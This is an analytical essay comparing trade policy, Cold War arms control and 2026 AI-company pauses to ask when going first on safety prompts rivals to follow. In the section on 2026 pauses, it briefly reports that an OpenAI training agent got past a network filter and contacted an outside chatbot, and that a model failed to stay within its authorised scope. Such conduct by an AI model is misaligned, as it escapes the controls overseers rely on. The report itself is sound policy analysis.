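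Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in February 2026 that American companies and consumers had borne nearly 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs, which were meant to put pressure on other countries. This estimate counts against the view that a large country can make foreigners pay for its tariffs, although foreign sellers may lower their prices more over time.

The threat also had a weak legal basis. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency law Trump had used doesn't authorise tariffs, which left importers seeking refunds of well over $100 billion. The ruling didn't affect separate tariffs on products such as steel and cars. Trump replaced the cancelled tariffs with a general 10% tariff under another law, which allows it for only 150 days unless Congress extends it, and his administration said it would use new Section 301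 investigations to impose longer-lasting tariffs. A government that made a concession to avoid a tariff has less reason to keep its word once a court has struck the tariff down.

### Rules that spread without an agreement

The rules of a large market can sometimes change foreign companies' behaviour without anyone threatening or persuading another government. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the *Brussels effect*. A company that sells in Europe must follow European product rules, and it may follow them everywhere if making two versions is expensive.

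Phone chargers are a clear example. In 2022, without needing a promise from the United States or anyone else, the EU passed a law requiring new phones sold there from the end of 2024 to charge through a USB-C port. Apple had opposed the rule and had used its own connector on iPhones since 2012. In September 2023 it switched the iPhone 15 to USB-C worldwide, although American law didn't require it.

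The effect is weaker when a company can easily treat markets differently. Before Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe out of contracts with its Irish subsidiary so that the law wouldn't cover them. AI is probably a mixed case. Training is expensive and companies would rather do it once, so a rule about how they train or test a model could spread to other markets, but a rule about what a chatbot may say is easier to apply in only one region. A company can also keep a product out of a market if it finds the rules too demanding, which is a bigger risk for a middle power than for the EU. And a rule that applies when a company sells a model doesn't cover a model it uses only internally.

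### Where the comparison breaks down

A tariff cut usually benefits the country that makes it. Its stand-alone value, u, is positive for a small country, and even for Britain in 1846 it was only slightly below zero. This is a large part of why so many countries cut tariffs unilaterally, and it makes the World Bank's 66% weak evidence of how often an actor should take a measure that puts it at a disadvantage.

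The losses from opening a market too early are also fairly mild. Britain's terms of trade worsened by about 2% in Irwin and Chepeliev's model, and a later government could have restored the duties. A company that pauses training while its rival continues may lose a lead it can't recover, and if the leader in AI does capture most of the gains, the company that paused won't get a second chance to negotiate. The 1934 Act is a better guide than the Corn Laws for measures that carry this risk.

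Better protection against theft is much more like a tariff cut. Careful testing can be too, if it prevents a disaster that would ruin the company or kill its customers. Foreign tariffs gave Britain no such reason to act, so the case for acting alone is stronger for some safety measures than it was for free trade.

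## What arms control shows

A country that scraps a weapon may end up weaker than a rival that keeps it, so arms control resembles an AI race more closely than trade does. Governments have sometimes given something up in the hope that a rival would follow, and sometimes built a weapon partly to trade it away. The table lists six well-known first moves.

| First move | Sacrifice | Rivals' response | Time to response |
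|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, March 1958 | Small: a large series had just ended | The United States and Britain finished their own tests, then stopped | 7 months |
| US halt to atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Small: the last series had ended in 1962 | A treaty banning all but underground tests | 8 weeks |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Small: the military had little use for them | Soviet support for a ban, then a huge secret programme | 16 months |
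| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | Larger: the United States kept testing | No match | Nearly 19 months without one |
| US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Small: many were obsolete | Similar Soviet pledges | 8 days |
| US pledge not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles, April 2022 | Small: no such test since 2008 | Dozens of countries joined, but not Russia or China | No match from either by the end of 2025 |

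### Three halts to nuclear testing

When the Soviet Union announced its halt to testing in 1958, it reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain carried on. The offer looked like propaganda because the United States was about to begin a long series of tests, which went ahead. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open, if the Soviet Union held off too. By then the Soviet Union was preparing to test again. Its last two tests came in early November, after the talks had begun, and then all three countries stopped for nearly three years.

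The Soviet announcement probably put some pressure on Eisenhower, but he had other reasons to stop testing. Radioactive fallout was alarming voters in many countries, and that summer scientists from both sides had agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests.

No one had signed an agreement to halt testing, however. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had obviously been preparing during the talks. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did, but needed almost eight months to resume in the atmosphere. President Kennedy said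 in 1962 that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

Fifteen months later he more or less did. In a speech on 10 June 1963, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The commitment was conditional, but the United States kept it from the start instead of waiting for a reply. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. In July negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in only ten days, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19 in September.

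The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), saw these months as a real-life test of the kind of small conciliatory steps that Osgood had recommended. Khrushchev said he would stop building strategic bombers. The two governments dropped objections to each other's positions at the United Nations and set up a hotline, and in the autumn Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. Etzioni thought the first gestures had lowered tension enough to make negotiation possible. On his account, the process slowed in the autumn as Kennedy worried about moving too fast for public opinion at home, and ended when he was assassinated.

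Other events could also explain the treaty, which weakens this reading. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders only eight months before the speech. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty. Kennedy may have helped the test-ban negotiations along, but they had been going on since 1958, and the three governments had already agreed to hold new talks in Moscow, which he announced in the same speech.

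The treaty also covered only what each side could check from a distance. A ban on underground tests would have needed inspectors. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so underground tests stayed legal. The United States carried out at least twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing is the best test of whether an example can move a reluctant rival, and it didn't move the United States while it lasted. He started it on the 40th anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, invited the United States to join, and extended it several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Reagan's officials said that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before the halt and that they couldn't verify a ban. They also said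 that a country relying on nuclear weapons had to keep testing them. If they meant this last reason, the two sides were not in a stag hunt, because the United States would have preferred to keep testing even if the Soviet Union had stopped for good.

The halt had some effect outside the Reagan administration. In 1986 Soviet officials let scientists working with an American environmental group set up seismometers near their main test site, a kind of access they had long resisted. That summer the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, then backed down before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. When Gorbachev declared another one-year halt in October 1991, Congress imposed one on a reluctant President Bush within a year, and the United States held to it through at least the end of 2025. The end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for the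 American halt than Gorbachev's first halt, though the first may have helped bring it about.

### Giving up weapons that were hardly worth keeping

Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers had concluded that they were slow and unreliable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also stood to gain if poorer countries saw no reason to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving them up was therefore worthwhile for the United States even if the Soviet Union did not do the same. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

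The convention had no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons work behind a civilian front organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme better.

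If the United States gave up its biological weapons first in order to disarm the Soviet Union, it failed. But it would have gained little by keeping them, since an American stockpile probably would not have made the Soviet Union more honest. The American mistake was to treat the Soviet signature on a treaty as proof that the Soviet Union had disarmed too.

The withdrawals of 1991 are the most impressive case. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush promised to bring home and destroy all American land-based short-range nuclear weapons, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships in normal times. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises. By contrast, formal negotiations on long-range weapons had just taken nine years to produce a treaty.

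The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* puts the number of US tactical weapons overseas in 1991 at nearly 5,000. In 1992 the United States finished withdrawing the ones it had promised to bring home, and it finished the destruction in 2003. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 21,700 weapons. By 2017 Russia had about 1,850, a fall of 85% to 91% depending on the starting estimate. By mid-1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory back to Russia, as they had promised.

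Russia's record against its specific pledges is much less clear, because nobody wrote down exactly what "eliminate" covered and neither side could inspect the other. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia hadn't said what had happened to several kinds of warhead, but it also told Arms Control Today that Russia had "for the most part" been keeping its promises. By 2020 the department was more pessimistic, and The Washington Times (2020) quoted its finding that Russia "no longer feels bound" by the pledge to eliminate nuclear warheads for its ground forces and stop producing them.

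Russia could make large cuts and still break its pledge because it had far more of these weapons than it could afford to look after, and it might have scrapped most of them without any pledge. According to NTI, the American Joint Staff had already recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive, troublesome and largely superseded by accurate conventional weapons. The attempted coup against Gorbachev that August had also convinced Bush that instability in the Soviet Union was dangerous. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow reciprocated for much the same reasons that Washington acted first. Bush's example therefore needed little force to draw a response, since neither government still wanted the weapons it was giving up and both feared stolen warheads more than they feared each other.

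Still, the speed mattered, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist less than three months after Gorbachev's reply. Negotiators still working out definitions would have lost their counterparts.

The United States gave up even less with its anti-satellite pledge of 2022. In November 2021 Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April the United States promised not to conduct such tests. It hadn't destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, and it has more satellites to lose to debris than any other country. Nearly 40 countries have made the same promise, including Japan, Britain and the members of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it.

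But the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite this way are Russia, China and India, and none of them had joined by the end of 2025. The countries that did join gave up something they had never done. Their joining may have made a future test more embarrassing, which is useful, but the number of countries that follow an example is weak evidence of its effect unless they include the rivals whose behaviour is dangerous.

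### Bargaining chips that worked and chips that stayed

When the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in November 1969, the United States had two new technologies it might have traded. One was Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. The other was MIRV, which put several warheads on one missile and aimed each at a different target.

The Safeguard missile defence system was unpopular and technically doubtful. An amendment to stop it failed in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Nixon's officials then told wavering senators that cancelling it would leave American negotiators with nothing to trade, and Congress kept funding it.

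Safeguard, the American missile defence system, helped the United States get limits on Soviet offensive missiles. The Soviet Union feared American defensive technology and wanted to limit it first, leaving offensive missiles for later. The United States wanted to stop the growth in Soviet offensive missiles and refused to settle one issue without the other. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two small defensive sites, along with a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon's government wanted disarmament, stability and advantage all at once, so it would be wrong to see the limits on Safeguard as purely a sacrifice for peace. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, at a cost of about $6 billion, and the House voted to close it the day after it became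 fully operational in October 1975.

Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed to stop the deployment of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. The United States began deploying them in June 1970, although the Senate had voted 72 to 6 that spring to urge a mutual halt to new strategic weapons. Both sides proposed a ban in the talks. The American version required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed tests, so the Soviet Union could have caught up in the technology while the United States had no way to check its factories. Neither side seems to have tried very hard to reconcile the two proposals.

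The official reason for MIRV had been to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The 1972 treaty limited those defences to a level that could never have stopped a large attack, but the United States kept deploying MIRV. The Soviet Union followed about five years behind. Its missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, so the United States lost its lead and began to worry about a Soviet first strike. By the mid-1980s each side had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, several times the Soviet total in 1970. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

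A ban on MIRV flight tests was a particularly bad thing to hold back because it had to come early. A country can't rely on MIRV until it has flown it many times, and the other side can watch the flights, so a ban would have been fairly easy to check in early 1969. Satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so most of the ban's value disappeared within a year or two, once the tests had succeeded.

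The United States eventually removed the extra warheads from its land-based missiles unilaterally, finishing in 2014. It kept them on its submarine-launched missiles, and Russia has kept them on both types.

It is hard to tell in advance which weapons a government will be willing to trade away. Safeguard had weak support in Congress, and the Soviet Union wanted it gone. The American military valued MIRV for its own sake, and as deployment went on, giving it up meant rebuilding a large part of the arsenal. A country can credibly threaten to keep a weapon it wants, but it also tends not to trade that weapon away.

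### Waiting for everyone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors ratify it. Britain, China and Russia had wanted to be sure the treaty would cover India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to being named and refused to sign. The Biological Weapons Convention had needed only 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

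Nearly 180 countries have ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, but at the end of 2025 nine of the 44 whose ratification it needs to take effect had not. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some holdouts also tie their decisions to those of other countries. Pakistan said in the 1990s that it wouldn't sign before India, and Egypt ties its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons. Even if each of the 44 countries independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

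The legal deadlock did less harm than it might have, because countries stopped testing without waiting for it to end. From the summer of 1998 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. The treaty's organisation has also built most of its planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the stations detected all six North Korean tests.

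Inspections did have to wait, because inspectors can visit a suspected test site only once the treaty is in force. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denies, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). The United States could not request an inspection because the treaty, which neither country has ratified, was not in force. The halts on testing are also weaker without it. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

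Putin had made a similar conditional offer a month earlier about New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. He offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 if the United States did the same. This was a good condition by the earlier tests for spotting a pretext, because it was specific, had a date and required Washington only to continue what it was already doing.

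Trump told reporters it sounded like a good idea, but he never gave a formal answer. He wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes a last attempt in Abu Dhabi, citing an Axios report that the two sides discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any extension had to be formal. So the treaty lapsed, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

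The United States had reasonable complaints. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so nobody could fully check the numbers. The treaty also left out Russia's tactical weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the State Department's Thomas DiNanno as saying that extending a treaty with only one nuclear power would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible.

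These arguments count against the old treaty but are weaker against a year's pause. Washington could have accepted the year and kept asking for China to join. It is hard to see what leverage refusing gave it, since Beijing had no stake in whether Russia and the United States kept to their limits for one more year. Refusal makes more sense if American officials wanted to be able to add warheads, because they now have to deter Russia and China together. A Russian envoy told Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that this was the real motive. Sputnik is Russian state media and the claim suits Moscow, but if it's right, a better Russian offer wouldn't have helped. It would also explain why Putin made the offer readily, since a freeze would have stopped the United States from using its spare capacity.

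Since then, the nuclear powers seem to have been waiting for one another. The United States won't accept limits without China. China, which has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, says those two must make large cuts before it accepts any (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too. By August a source was telling Moscow's Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September Peskov said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

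On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. Both could begin before the governments agree on who cuts its arsenal first.

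### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for why rivals usually don't let inspectors in, even though inspections could detect cheating. An inspector who can see that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also see how to attack the base. Any deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating in time, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal.

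The two requirements can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a deal holds only if a cheat has at least a 60% chance of getting caught. Satellites alone give 30%, and each site that inspectors visit adds 10 percentage points, so they need to visit three. But if visiting more than two would give away too many military secrets, no deal is possible, even though both sides would like one. A deal would become possible if better satellites could reach 60% without any visits, or if a less revealing kind of inspection made three visits safe.

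Coe and Vaynman describe two ways of verifying arms agreements in the Cold War: satellites and limited inspections. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles relied on inspections because satellites couldn't keep track of such small, mobile weapons. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The eventual deal used a sensor at one production site that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

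The same pattern appears between the world wars. Naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build in plain view. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft, because a civilian aircraft factory can switch to bombers. Britain also refused inspections, partly because it didn't want France to find out how low its stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard".

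More surprisingly, a deal is always possible in the model when inspection reveals no secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a side that breaks the deal ends up no better off than if there had been none, and both sides save money until then. On this view, the size of the prize matters less than whether inspectors can check compliance without learning too much. That is encouraging for people designing ways to check AI chips, but the model assumes that both sides lose by racing, so it doesn't cover a government that expects to win.

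Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises roughly this objection. It argues that both governments must be open to a deal before anyone can design inspections, and expresses doubt that today's rivals are. New START fits this argument better than it fits Coe and Vaynman's, since Putin's offer asked for no inspections and still got no answer. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a role again. According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

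Coe and Vaynman's theory also helps to explain when going first is useful. Tactical warheads are small, easy to hide and stored on military bases, so a treaty on them would have needed the kind of inspections that governments refuse. Bush and Gorbachev, who had little use for most of these weapons, instead made separate promises without any checks. As a result, 30 years later the United States still couldn't say how many Russia had destroyed.

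### How far to trust the famous cases

Critics of arms control say that history mostly shows democracies keeping bargains after their opponents have stopped. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to raise violations because doing so might end an agreement it has worked hard for. There is some evidence for this, since the United States first raised a Russian breach of the 1987 missile treaty in 2013 but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. Still, it did leave, and the critics' examples are as selective as anyone else's.

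Statistical studies avoid some of this by counting ordinary behaviour instead of famous episodes. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman examined about 40 years of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Studies of this kind score many reported events from hostile to friendly, then test whether one country's behaviour predicts what another does next, beyond what the second country's own past behaviour would predict. Many earlier studies covered only the two superpowers, and they disagreed about whether either responded to the other.

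Goldstein and Freeman found a fairly stable pattern in which governments mostly went on doing what they had been doing but also tended to return friendliness and hostility in kind. The responses weren't symmetrical, and what happened between two of the countries could affect the third. *Great-Power Cooperation under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) later used the results to build a model of relations between the United States and China.

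This is good evidence that conciliatory gestures can get a response. An AI company can't use it to estimate how likely rivals are to match a safety measure, though. Most of the events in such data are speeches, visits and minor agreements, and a country that responds warmly to a friendly speech may still ignore a test moratorium. It is also hard to tell from the data whether one government is responding to another or both are reacting to the same news.

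The main danger in relying on famous cases is that people remember the ones that worked. Suppose governments made 40 conciliatory first moves during the Cold War and rivals matched 10 of them. If historians still write about 8 of the successes but only 6 of the failures, a reader will think that 57% of first moves succeed, when the true figure is 25%. Nobody has a complete list of first moves, so the size of the real distortion is unknown.

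Governments also choose when to go first. Kennedy spoke when a negotiation was already arranged, and Bush gave up weapons that his own generals wanted to scrap. A leader who expects to be ignored, or who has a lot to lose, usually doesn't go first. The observed success rate is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the same leader took a step that required a real sacrifice.

The record of bargaining chips is biased in both directions. When a chip works, it leads to a treaty, and negotiators credit it in their memoirs. When it fails, it becomes an ordinary weapon, and after a few years few people remember that it was meant to be temporary. But some governments may have been right to hold out against a bad deal, and those cases are also easy to overlook because no deal was made.

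Of the six first moves in the table, only Gorbachev's 1985 halt meant giving up something valuable for a long time while the main rival carried on, and the rival did not follow. One case is far too few to estimate f, but this one looks most like a company pausing its training alone.

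## What happened when AI developers moved first

History has few cases of somebody giving up something valuable while a rival carried on, but researchers can create them in an experiment. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online each played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had done. These were a player's payoffs for the round:

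| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

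Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each player gets 59 if both always choose Safe and can expect about 7 if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and so can expect about 99.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a 90% maximum would make players more careful than a 60% one, but it didn't. Players' appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

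The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player did next. In a simple analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. But some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout, which makes players look more responsive than they were. In an analysis that allows for this, the 70% falls to 57% or 64%, depending on the player's own last move, and the rise from 50% to 57% isn't quite statistically significant. So players probably did match each other, but less than the simple analysis suggests.

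The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title implies. Its chart shows players choosing Unsafe more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. In the regressions, this effect is significant in only one of four versions, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. In that case, a one-step lead would cut a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, a lead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. The researchers looked at matching and position only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on either result.

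Restraint seems to draw some restraint in return, which is encouraging for a company thinking of going first. But the players couldn't talk, make promises or inspect each other, so the experiment can't show whether an announced first step works better than a silent one. They also saw every move their rival made, which AI companies don't. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the only reason to fear a careless rival was that it might win. And even the smallest lead won everything, which probably made players much more reluctant to fall slightly behind than a company would be.

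### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* put AI language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the seven models in the main comparison, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

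Some models matched their rivals' moves and others hardly did. The rival's previous move was the most useful predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The gap between the players mattered more for GPT-5-nano, as did the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind makes a player reckless. But when one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as comfortable with high risk, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the player in last place.

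Language models also probably don't always understand the race. The researchers checked this in detail with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better. Even so, I-go-if-you-go behaviour in a language model is poor evidence of how a company's board would behave, and the human results are more useful here despite their problems.

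### The pauses of 2026

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is a better test, though a messy one. In August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

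OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

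| Date in 2026 | First move | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its two-week training pause | Anthropic disclosed a partial pause on 31 August; DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August and Google a smaller Gemini model on 2 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses its halted evaluations and paused training environments | OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
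| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | OpenAI promised the same; Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the essay but made no such promise; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Google's announcement came two days later |
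| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay, a pause in general releases and a 14-day wait | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day; the others had had little time to respond by early December |

The releases in the table don't show that rivals took advantage of a pause. A company usually spends months training and testing a model, so Google must have been working on Argon long before OpenAI stopped. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei. These releases show that OpenAI's customers had alternatives, which is a competitive loss for OpenAI even if Google never reacted to the pause.

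The companies that paused also released products themselves. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its August measures. A company can hold back one kind of training while still selling finished models, so "pause" can refer to sacrifices of very different sizes.

Zuckerberg argued that companies didn't need to make a sacrifice together, but he claimed that Meta had made one alone. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had given up some time to market, while Musk, who agreed with Amodei, hadn't promised to give up anything. Counting only declarations of support would miss this difference and make Meta look like the main dissenter.

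### How embedded evaluators spread

Sam Altman replied to Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators on the day Amodei's essay came out, posting that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The magazine's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

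On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to those Anthropic had set out on its own 17 days earlier.

But the commitment seems to have weakened. An auditor can visit once a year and read what the company hands over, while an embedded evaluator can notice things the company didn't mean to show. According to thezvi, even the two companies that promised embedded evaluators aren't giving them full employee-like access, though he thinks letting them in is good. He blames the companies' need to protect their intellectual property, which makes real access expensive and annoying. If he's right, embedding evaluators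 is a bigger sacrifice than it looked in September, and the companies have responded by offering less access.

Amodei says good practices spread through recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Recruiting can't explain Altman's reply, which came within hours and answered a public challenge on a subject the industry was already discussing.

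### Anthropic's November steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He also listed what Anthropic was already doing alone.

The largest measure was the training delay of at least six weeks. It moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The pause in general releases would last until the company got better at spotting misuse.

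UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees were following. It also reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the lost time.

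*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead, minus whatever time the smaller projects recovered. That is a much larger sacrifice than letting evaluators in.

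The 14-day wait is a much smaller measure. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work during that time. The technology blogger Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone. Although Amodei doesn't describe it this way, the commitment is conditional in practice, since Anthropic waits two weeks on its own and would wait longer once a law also bound its rivals.

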